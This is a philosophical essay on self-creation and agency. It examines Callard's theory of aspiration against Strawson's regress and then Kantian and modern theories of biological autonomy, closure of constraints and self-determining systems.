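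Dewey thought that such a self would also weaken responsibility. When people say "You did that" to John Smith, they mean a particular man with his own habits, desires and gaps in his knowledge. The further we separate his self from these, the less the act has to do with him. Dewey held that a choice is the normal conclusion of weighing different ends against one another, and that it needs no extra agent, just as drawing a conclusion from evidence needs none. This explains why the act is John Smith's, but his choices then depend on how much each end already matters to him. To have any say in that, he must be able to come to value something new through his own efforts.

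### New values and old ones

The American philosopher Agnes Callard thinks that people do this regularly. Callard (2018) starts *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, by turning Strawson's argument into a dilemma about values. For her, valuing something involves feelings and motives as well as judging it to be good. If someone's new value follows from values they already had, they have only worked out what they already cared about. If it does not, it came to them by accident or from outside, so they did not bring about the change themselves.

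A woman whose doctor recommended walking may come to care about her daily walk, but she does so because she already wanted to be healthy. A man who wakes from a brain injury with a passion for opera has a new value but did nothing to acquire it.

Callard thinks that philosophers have mostly described changes of the first sort. Some, including Frankfurt, have stressed people's ability to step back from a desire and approve or disapprove of it. But people judge their desires by the values they already have, so they cannot acquire new values this way. A woman might realise that, as a feminist, she ought to care about a certain kind of activism, and still not care about it.

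She could go further and try to change, as people do when they join a gym hoping that they will come to enjoy exercise. Callard agrees that this often works, but the values that guide the change are still the ones the person started with. Callard discusses a real banker, described by the philosopher Jean Hampton, who had wanted to be a clown as a teenager. His parents discouraged him, so he went to MIT, then to Silicon Valley, and finally to Wall Street, before giving it all up for clown school. He needed courage to resist other people's expectations, but he had known what he wanted since he was a boy.

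The philosopher Joseph Raz compares commitments to promises. A father who promises his son fireworks creates a new duty for himself, and in Raz's view people similarly create new reasons for themselves by taking up new goals. Callard objects that we can ask why the father made the promise. If an earlier commitment led him to make it, the same question arises about that commitment, and if nothing led him to make it, the promise was arbitrary.

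In all these accounts, an earlier self has authority over a later one. Callard thinks this starts the regress, because the earlier self's authority can only come from a still earlier self. Far enough back, the self is too undeveloped to create anything.

### Learning to love music

Callard's alternative is aspiration, which is working to acquire a value one does not yet fully grasp. Her main example is someone who wants to learn to appreciate classical music. Suppose a student called Maya hears a string quartet because a friend has a spare ticket. She is bored for most of the evening, but a passage near the end makes her think she has been missing something, and she signs up for a class.

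At first Maya does not behave much like a music lover. She wants her teacher's approval. She arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she cannot back out and see a film, and she pinches herself to stay awake during the performance. She gets through an opera by promising herself a chocolate bar. If asked why she does all this, she can say that she wants to understand music better, but that answer does not satisfy her. Callard remarks that such a student does not even fully know why she is buying a bus pass to get to the class.

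Callard calls Maya's reason "proleptic", meaning that Maya acts on it in anticipation of a reason she does not have yet. Part of it appeals to her now, and the rest will be clear to her only when she loves music. Her interest is therefore neither a consequence of her old values nor an accident. Callard thinks that Strawson's dilemma hides this possibility because it is based on the assumption that people either have a value or lack it, whereas they can also partly grasp one and want to grasp it better.

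Aquinas's sick man knows that he wants to be well but lacks a cure, so he can leave the medicine to a physician. Maya cannot leave appreciating music to her teacher, because that is what she is trying to learn. She also differs from the woman in Wang's example, who makes her general wish for a salary more specific. Callard compares cases like the woman's to wanting an entertaining evening without having decided on the entertainment. Someone who wants this can already see why it makes sense to finish work early. Maya's uncertainty affects everything she does for the sake of music, so she has to rely on other people to tell her whether she is doing it well.

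Some years later Maya listens without effort, holds a season ticket and is annoyed when she has to miss a concert. Callard says that the earlier Maya caused the later one, but that the later Maya sets the standard by which the earlier one is judged. It made sense for Maya to pinch herself at concerts, though doing so is not a sign of loving music, because it was a step towards listening without needing to. We can see this only by comparing what she did with what she was trying to become able to do. The earlier Maya looks up to the later one and hopes to deserve her approval, rather than approving her in advance.

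### Whether the later self can set the standard

Explaining an earlier self by a later one sounds like backward causation. Callard replies that the later Maya does not cause anything in the past. The student's hunches, wishes and efforts bring about the music lover, and Callard has no objection to describing the whole process in terms of efficient causes. Her claim is about which self should be judged by the other, and she thinks that order need not match the order in time.

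Hume and Spinoza could both accept the causal part of this. But Spinoza's model of human nature counts as good only because people already want to approach it, whereas for Callard their present wants need correcting. Maya wants her teacher's praise and the chocolate, and she hopes to become someone who does not need them.

Callard's account therefore resembles explanation by a final cause, but it avoids the old puzzle of how something that does not yet exist can move anyone. Maya's present grasp of music moves her, and her later self is only the standard for judging whether she has succeeded.

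A version of the puzzle returns if Maya never becomes the person she aims to be. Suppose she dies after a month of classes. The later Maya never exists, yet it still seems true that pinching herself was sensible and that skipping the rehearsals was a mistake. If we judge these acts by the person she would have become, we need some reason to choose the Maya who loves music over the others she might have become, including one who gave up and took pride in being unpretentious. Maya's own idea of the person she wanted to become is too sketchy to settle this.

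The simplest answer is that music was already worth loving before Maya heard any. Callard considers the suggestion that this value guides people like Maya. She replies that it guides beginners only in an odd, imperfect way, which we can understand only by looking at the proper appreciation they are working towards. She is right about how to make sense of the pinching. But a fully appreciative listener can show us what the beginner is aiming at without being the reason that aim is worthwhile.

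The difference matters when people learn to love something bad. A recruit to a cult might struggle through tedious meetings, lean on more experienced members, and after years become a devoted follower who is grateful to his younger self for persevering. If the later self's approval were enough to set the standard, his efforts would be as well directed as Maya's. Callard does not accept this. In the book's next chapter, *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, she argues that aspiration is a form of learning, and that people cannot learn what is not there. Someone can work hard at becoming a gangster, but if there is no value in being one, he is not aspiring.

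This restriction deals with the cult case, but it gives the value a larger role in the account than the later self. On this view, Maya's aim is hers because of how she came to have it, and it is good because of what music is.

### Why she began

An interviewer for the online magazine 3:AM asked Callard what made her become a philosopher. She replied "I did", and began her explanation with what she is "constitutionally" like. Strawson would have expected this, because he argues that what people choose depends on how they already are.

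Maya started with a spare ticket and a few minutes of music. Callard accepts that aspiration can begin with a chance encounter like this. Her example is a person who happens to find himself among the restaurants of Osaka and becomes interested in food. But she thinks outside influences explain only the earliest stages, because turning a moment's interest into a passion takes years of the person's own work.

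Strawson can agree that Maya did the work and still ask why she did it. Suppose her friend Tom was at the same concert, enjoyed the same passage, and had forgotten it by the weekend. Maya may have been more patient than Tom, or more troubled that other people could hear something she could not. She did not choose to be like that. Strawson says that how people are moved to change themselves, and how far they succeed, depend on how they already are. Each later step in Maya's progress depended partly on earlier ones, and the first depended on her temperament and an evening out, neither of which she had arranged.

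*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of *Aspiration*, makes this question harder to avoid. It objects that Callard's aspirants have no desire for their pursuits, only an intellectual respect for them. If that were true of Maya, chocolate and her teacher's approval would have to keep her going, and she would be acting on her old values. Callard can answer that Maya already appreciates music a little and that this appreciation motivates her. That is a more believable description of a student, but it means that Maya did not acquire her initial appreciation by aspiring.

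So Callard's account only moves Strawson's regress of responsibility back to the first spark of interest and to whatever made Maya receptive to it. Callard says her chapter on self-creation is not about moral responsibility. In the next chapter, she defends a responsibility that comes in degrees and falls far short of the kind that could justify heaven or hell. People are responsible for their good values to the extent that they reached them by aspiring.

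Callard's account is more successful against the separate regress about authority. Strawson's fourth step is that a reasoned choice about how to be requires principles that the chooser already has. If Maya could take up music only because an earlier principle of hers justified it, we would have to ask what justified that principle, and so on. But Maya was guided by a value that she was still learning to see, and she could recognise that her view of it was poor. She did not rely on the authority of her old values, some of which favoured seeing a film instead. This shows that people can reason their way towards an aim that they could not have derived from the aims they had.

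Maya also ended up with much more than she received from outside. The spare ticket gave her a few good minutes, while years of listening taught her to tell a fine performance from a routine one and to care about the difference. Unlike one of Whitehead's occasions, Maya existed before she cared about music, so she could work on her own values without having to exist before herself. But she did so with an interest and a temperament she had not chosen.

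## Living things that maintain themselves: Kant and theories of biological autonomy

People don't choose to want food, warmth or sleep, just as Maya didn't choose her temperament. They want these things from birth because the human body needs them to stay alive. Some philosophers and biologists think an agent's own ends begin with such needs. They argue that because a living thing keeps itself alive, it has an end that no maker or user gave it.

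The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790) called a thing a natural end if it is "both cause and effect of itself", and gave a tree as his example. Such a thing is *causa sui* in the sense of "cause of itself". Kant denied that we can know whether anything in nature really has an end, but later theorists have tried to show that living things do.

### The tree and the watch

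Kant's tree produces itself in several ways. As a member of a species, it produces other trees of the same kind. As an individual, it grows by turning water, air and minerals into wood, which its surroundings do not contain, whereas a snowball grows by collecting more snow. Its parts also keep one another alive. The tree produces leaves, the leaves nourish the tree, and it dies if it keeps losing them. Kant adds that a bud from one tree can grow on another and still produce its own kind, so we can think of each branch as a separate tree living on the rest.

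A tree does not bring about its own first existence in any of these cases. An oak grows from an acorn that another oak produced. Its state last year causes its state this year, and the leaves that feed the wood this summer are not the ones the wood will produce next spring. Nothing has to exist before itself, so the priority objection does not apply. But the meaning of "itself" varies, since the oak that drops the acorn and the oak that grows from it are the same only in kind.

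Kant contrasts the tree with a watch. One wheel of a watch moves another, and each wheel is there for the sake of the rest, but no wheel makes another. A watch does not replace a missing part, repair itself or produce more watches. The cause of its parts is outside it, in a watchmaker who had an idea of the whole. Howison's clock, similarly, could run for ever but could not have made its own spring. Kant says that a machine has only the power to move, whereas an organism also has a "formative power", which it passes on to materials that lack it.

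For Kant, an organism is a natural end, which means that each part exists *by means of* the others and *for the sake of* them. The wheel of a watch exists for the sake of the other parts but not by means of them, so a watch is not a natural end. Medieval readers had found both ideas in the phrase *causa sui*, but they applied it to persons, and a person could meet one condition without the other, as the enslaved steward did.

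Kant also distinguishes natural ends from things that are merely useful. In the far north, snow lets people travel by sledge, reindeer pull the sledges, and the sea washes up driftwood for building. He thinks it is rash to conclude that these things exist for the people who use them, since we do not see why anyone has to live there. A leaf, by contrast, helps maintain its own tree whether or not the tree is useful to anybody.

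### A guide for studying nature

Leaves help to keep a tree alive, but it does not follow that they exist for that purpose. Kant understood final causes on the model of human planning. A landlord builds a house because he thinks of the rent it will bring, and the house then produces the rent. The house and the rent can each cause the other because the rent first exists as a thought. But nothing in the tree has a thought of the whole tree. If someone outside the tree had that thought and made the tree to match it, the tree would be an artefact like the watch.

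Kant's solution was to locate the idea of the whole tree in the mind of the person studying it. The idea helps them see how the parts fit together, but it does not produce the parts. He calls it a regulative concept, which guides our investigation, rather than a constitutive one, which would tell us what the object is really like. An anatomist who finds small flaps inside a vein will ask what they are for, and may discover that they stop blood from flowing backwards. Kant thought that anatomists could no more give up the maxim that nothing in an organism is in vain than physicists could give up the maxim that nothing happens by chance. But he held that we use the idea of purpose to study nature "without any pretence to explain" nature by it.

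In section 75 of the book, which *Critique of Judgment §§75-77* gives in another translation, Kant distinguishes the claim that only a cause with intentions could produce certain natural things from the claim that human minds can make sense of those things only by thinking of such a cause. He thinks we are entitled only to the second claim, which is about how we think rather than how those things are produced.

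Kant had rejected two bolder explanations of how living things are organised. The first was that matter itself is alive, which he thought contradicted what matter is. The second was that a soul organises the body, but such a soul would either need an already organised body to work with or stand outside the body as a craftsman stands outside his product. He concluded that, strictly speaking, the organisation of living things is not like any kind of causation we know.

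Biologists have since learned much about how trees make wood and how cells divide, so this kind of causation is less mysterious than it was in 1790. But we could describe completely how a leaf makes sugar and still not know whether the leaf is there *for* the tree. To drop Kant's restriction, someone has to explain how an end can exist in nature without anyone having it in mind.

### From Kant to closure

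In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) argue that living things determine themselves because the effects of what they do help to maintain the conditions they need to exist.

Theorists of biological autonomy trace the scientific study of how living things maintain themselves to the nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard. Bernard observed that an animal's internal environment stays much the same while its surroundings change, and that every part of the body helps maintain the conditions the other parts need. Later researchers described this stability in terms of feedback. But a thermostat also uses feedback to hold a temperature steady, and it does nothing to maintain itself, so theorists looked for something more specific to life.

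In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term *autopoiesis*, "self-making", for a system whose parts produce one another and so produce the system. In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) contrast such systems with machines. A computer's parts do not disintegrate when someone takes it apart, whereas an organism's parts depend on the whole for their existence. But they object that the theory of autopoiesis does not specify which parts form this circle of production, or how the circle relates to the matter and energy that constantly pass through an organism. Without those details, it is hard to say how a cell differs from natural cycles that nobody thinks make themselves, such as the water cycle.

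Robert Rosen, a theoretical biologist, gave a more exact account in *Life Itself* (1991), which Montévil and Mossio summarise. He returned to two of Aristotle's causes, the material and the efficient. When something turns A into B, A is the material cause of B, and whatever does the turning is the efficient cause. In a bakery, dough is the material cause of the bread and the oven is an efficient cause. The bakery did not make its oven, so explaining where the oven came from takes us to an oven factory, and then to whatever made the factory's machines. Rosen thought that an organism, by contrast, produces all of its own efficient causes. He called this being "closed to efficient causation", and held that a material system is an organism if and only if it is closed in this way.

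A cell's ribosomes, for instance, assemble its proteins, and are themselves partly made of proteins that other ribosomes assembled. We can trace these makers back within the cell until we reach ribosomes it inherited when its parent cell divided. Closure therefore leaves the regress of makers in place, but makes it run through earlier living things rather than outside manufacturers.

Montévil and Mossio think Rosen's account is too abstract for biologists to apply because it does not specify what the efficient causes in a real organism are. They propose that these causes are constraints.

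### How a heart and its arteries maintain each other

Montévil and Mossio define a constraint as something that affects a process while staying the same over the period in question. Their example is a slope that an object slides down. The slope affects how the object moves, but the sliding does not produce or repair the slope. Whether something counts as a constraint depends on the period we consider. A stone step constrains anyone who walks on it today, but over centuries people's feet wear it away.

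The heart and arteries can illustrate how constraints maintain one another. The heart pumps the blood, and the arteries direct its flow. During a single heartbeat, an artery stretches a little but otherwise stays the same. The cells in its wall need the oxygen and nutrients that the heart pumps around the body, and they die if the heart stops. The heart muscle in turn gets its oxygen through arteries, and it dies if those arteries are blocked.

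Montévil and Mossio call this kind of mutual dependence "closure of constraints". A real body has far more than two constraints, and it is closed only in this respect, since it still takes in food and air and gives off heat.

Mossio and Bich argue that closure gives an organism a goal. The heart's contractions help to maintain the body, and the body maintains the heart, so the heart exists today partly because of what it did yesterday. They therefore identify an organism's goal with the conditions of its own existence. A knife's goal is to cut things, not to maintain itself, and that goal comes from the people who make and use knives.

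In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) define the functions of an organism's parts as causal relations subject to closure. On this definition, pumping is a function of the heart because the upkeep of the body, including the heart, depends on it. Making a thumping sound is not a function, although hearts do that just as regularly. The definition also supplies a standard of success, by which a heart that quivers instead of pumping is failing, even if no doctor has ever examined a heart.

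Two things can maintain each other, even though they cannot produce each other, because maintenance takes time. As López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) emphasise in *A Matter of Time*, a constraint acts over one period and decays over another, and other processes must renew it before it fails. For example, today's heartbeats keep an artery alive, and the artery will help keep the heart alive tomorrow.

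An organism therefore helps to cause its continued existence, but not its beginning. A living body renews its own parts, which gives it a modest version of a power Descartes thought people lack, the power to keep themselves in existence. It does not, though, sustain the existence of the matter that makes up those parts.

### Organisms and machines

López-Díaz and Gershenson use all four of Aristotle's causes to describe living things. In a cell, the material causes include nutrients, and the efficient causes include the enzymes that transform them. A gene's sequence is a formal cause, because it specifies which protein the cell will make. The final cause of a process, such as membrane repair, is that it helps maintain the organisation that makes the process possible. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat these causes as roles in an explanation, not as four different forces, and one structure can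 have more than one role.

They say that an artefact's final cause is typically external, because a designer or user decides what a hammer or a thermostat is for. They describe the goals of present machines, their repair and the interpretation of their signals as "predominantly externally anchored". But they think that a synthetic system could count as an agent if it renewed its own constraints, had its own standards of viability and could anticipate the future. They also deny that an internal final cause alone is enough to distinguish every organism from every possible machine.

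López-Díaz and Gershenson think that agency requires anticipation as well as self-maintenance. They call a system autonomous if it renews its own constraints, and goal-directed if it tends to preserve or restore the conditions it needs. An agent must also act in light of what may happen, and must itself maintain and revise the organisation that lets it do so. For example, an animal shivers to restore its body temperature, but it acts in anticipation when it heads for shelter before a storm.

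López-Díaz and Gershenson explain an animal's anticipation of a storm by present states and traces of the past, which influence what the animal does next. The future storm does not cause the behaviour. This is similar to the reading of Aquinas on which the thought of health, rather than health itself, moves the sick man.

### Self-causing systems

In *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain*, Ellis (2020) makes the stronger claim that agency depends on self-causation. He quotes the philosopher Alicia Juarrero, who writes that complex adaptive systems "exhibit true self-cause". The parts of such a system interact to form a whole, which then regulates and constrains the parts. When a woman practises a new piano piece, for instance, she changes the connections between her neurons, and these connections affect what the neurons do the next time she plays.

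Ellis also prints an exchange with the physicist Carlo Rovelli, who disagrees. Rovelli accepts that we need higher-level ideas to understand what people do, but he argues that anything we describe at a higher level is also an arrangement of particles. He imagines people on two planets who play chess under slightly different rules. The rules affect their moves, but only because the players on each planet have different memories and therefore different connections in their brains. In his view, the initial arrangement of particles determines what happens later, or at least how probable each outcome is, if we include everything that matters.

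Ellis agrees that this is true over very short periods, when the connections in a brain stay fixed. Over longer periods, he replies, new information arrives and the connections change, so the particles in a brain now do not determine what it will do later. But Rovelli had already said that we must include the person's surroundings. And if a brain's later states depend on outside information, the brain is less of a cause of itself. Ellis also points out that molecules in cells move at random, and that organisms select the outcomes that meet their needs. Rovelli could reply that this selecting is also something particles do.

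We can accept closure of constraints without settling this dispute, because a heart helps keep arteries alive whether or not it is more than an arrangement of particles.

### Starting an action from within

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, try to show how a higher level could have effects of its own, in order to explain how an act can begin with an agent. If we trace an arm movement back from the muscles to the motor cortex and then to earlier brain activity, no point stands out as the one where the person started it. Imagining a little agent inside the brain only raises the same question about that agent.

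The proposed system has two levels. The lower level consists of physical quantities that change continuously, including those of the body and its surroundings. The higher level sets equations for the lower level to satisfy. Any difference between the two sides of an equation is an error, and the lower level adjusts itself until the error is zero.

Suppose operation X multiplies a number by 3, operation Y adds 2, and the current equation requires that applying X and Y in either order give the same result. If we start from 5, adding first gives (5 + 2) × 3 = 21 and multiplying first gives (5 × 3) + 2 = 17, so the error is 4. The lower level can remove the error by changing the multiplier from 3 to 1, because both orders then give 7. The system is now at rest. Suppose the higher level then sets a new equation, which requires X alone and Y alone to give the same result. X now gives 5 and Y gives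 7, so the error is 2, and the system starts adjusting again although nothing outside it has changed. Ohmura and colleagues have neural networks in mind rather than simple sums, but their networks would start to act in the same way.

The higher level changes its equations by its own law, which can depend on experience but not on the lower-level quantities that the system adjusts. Ohmura and colleagues say this law plays the role of the "I" that starts actions. But any real system has to store the current equation physically. The higher level seems independent of the lower one only because Ohmura and colleagues do not count this physical store as part of the lower level. Rovelli could treat the store as one more arrangement of particles.

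Ohmura and colleagues also want an agent to determine its own goals. Their system can generate its own targets, but they concede that it is "not yet fully clear" how it could determine meaningful goals internally. In the example, whether X and Y agree makes no difference to the system's welfare. The law that selects the equations must also come from somewhere, so Strawson could ask the same question about it as he does about people's principles of choice.

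An experiment with simulated creatures shows that an action can come largely from within even when somebody else sets its goal. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) evolved creatures that moved left or right to catch small falling blocks and avoid larger ones. Each creature's "brain" had at most eight on-off elements (two sensors, two motors and four internal elements). After 30,000 generations, the researchers measured how much each element contributed to the creatures' movements. Internal elements made up a larger share of the immediate causes of movement in successful creatures with one sensor than in creatures that did the same task with two. But Juel and colleagues had decided which blocks the creatures should catch.

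### Needs and aims

Closure could supply part of what these systems lack. An animal dies if its blood sugar falls too low, so eating is good for it without a designer having to decide that.

But a living thing can need something without aiming at it, if an aim is something that an agent pursues. Sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C long before anybody had heard of it, so they could not have been trying to get it as such. An oak needs water, and roots that grow towards water help keep it alive, but it is doubtful that an oak wants anything.

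Mossio and Bich could fairly reply that they are not talking about wants. Aristotle, too, thought that teeth grow for the sake of biting without anyone intending it. But an end of this kind cannot attract a mind in the way Howison thought an ideal does. The animal heading for shelter seems to be pursuing something, which is a good reason to follow López-Díaz and Gershenson in requiring anticipation as well as closure.

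A follower of Hume might object even to calling an organism's upkeep an end. The heart pushes blood, the blood carries oxygen, and the oxygen keeps muscle cells working, all by ordinary efficient causation. Mossio and Bich do not claim any other force is at work. They can reply that, through these causes, the effects of an organ's activity explain why the organ is still there, and that "end" is a good name for the role of those effects.

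However, some things we would not normally credit with ends seem to fit a similar pattern. A log fire heats the wood, and the hot wood gives off gas that feeds the flames. Mossio and Bich reply that a circle of causes is not enough, because the system must also constrain itself. In the water cycle, for example, the sun, gravity and the shape of the land determine where rainwater goes, and the cycle as a whole does not direct itself. They say that theorists disagree about whether any simple physical systems constrain themselves, and they accept that such systems would have ends if they did. López-Díaz and Gershenson deny that flames are autonomous. Mossio and Bich's position is consistent, but anyone who is sure that a flame could not have ends will suspect that they have defined self-maintenance rather than purpose.

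### Aims that cost the agent its life

Mossio and Bich say that a living thing's goal and its existence are "one and the same thing". But living things sometimes act in ways that don't maintain them. A honeybee that stings a bear usually leaves its sting in the bear's skin and dies, and Pacific salmon die soon after swimming upstream to spawn. Kant counted reproduction as one of the ways in which a tree produces itself, but a salmon's offspring are other fish, so producing them doesn't maintain the salmon.

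Perhaps the relevant system is larger than one animal. Mossio and Bich allow that some systems larger than organisms, such as ecosystems, might have closure, and a bee colony seems a good candidate. The sting would then help maintain the colony, as the death of a white blood cell can help maintain a body. But the bee would be dying for the colony's end rather than its own, like Aristotle's slave, who exists for another.

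Human beings are a harder case. Suppose a woman hears a stranger's child crying in a burning building and goes in, knowing she will probably die. Spinoza, who also made self-preservation fundamental, attributed suicide to outside causes, but this woman may be acting on the value she holds most firmly.

One could say that she is maintaining herself as the kind of person who does not abandon a child. López-Díaz and Gershenson describe some systems as open-ended, meaning they can rebuild the standards that define their own viability. This might apply to people who would sooner die than live in a certain way. But we could redescribe any aim this way. If buying a season ticket is how Maya maintains herself as a music lover, then "self-maintenance" just means doing what one cares about, and it no longer explains why people care about one thing and not another.

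More plausibly, self-maintenance makes aims possible without determining what they are. The woman can care about the child only because she is a living body with a working brain. But her body's self-maintenance does not explain why she puts the child first or show that she is the source of that aim.

### Natural selection as a rival explanation

Most biologists who speak of ends in nature explain them by natural selection rather than by closure. On this view, a trait exists because of what earlier instances of it did. Hearts are for pumping because animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, who inherited similar hearts. This also answers Aristotle's argument about teeth by explaining, without appeal to coincidence or to an end, why useful teeth recur in every generation.

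Selection also explains the bee and the salmon better than closure does. Worker bees seldom reproduce, but they protect relatives that carry many of the same genes when they sting an intruder. Salmon that used all their strength to spawn presumably left more young than salmon that held some back.

Mossio and Bich reply that selection can act only on organisms that already survive and reproduce, so an explanation by selection relies on some account of how they do it. They also object that such explanations concern the past and leave out what a trait does for an organism now. Suppose a mutation gives one fish a protein that stops its blood from freezing. The protein has no function in this fish if functions depend on past selection, because selection has not yet acted on it. If functions depend on closure, it has one as soon as it helps keep the fish alive, which seems the better answer.

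The two accounts partly answer different questions, one about how a part came to be common and the other about what it does for the organism that has it. They disagree more seriously about whose ends these are. Mossio and Bich argue that if selection is the source of ends in nature, then those ends belong to the lineage, the line of ancestors and descendants, rather than to the individual. They admit that it is unusual to say lineages have goals. If they are right, the salmon's last journey serves its lineage's end rather than its own, although nobody designed the fish to serve it.

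Natural selection probably helps explain why people find it hard to ignore a crying child. But the woman in the burning building wants a stranger's child to live. She is not trying to spread her genes, just as people who eat sweets are not usually trying to survive a famine.
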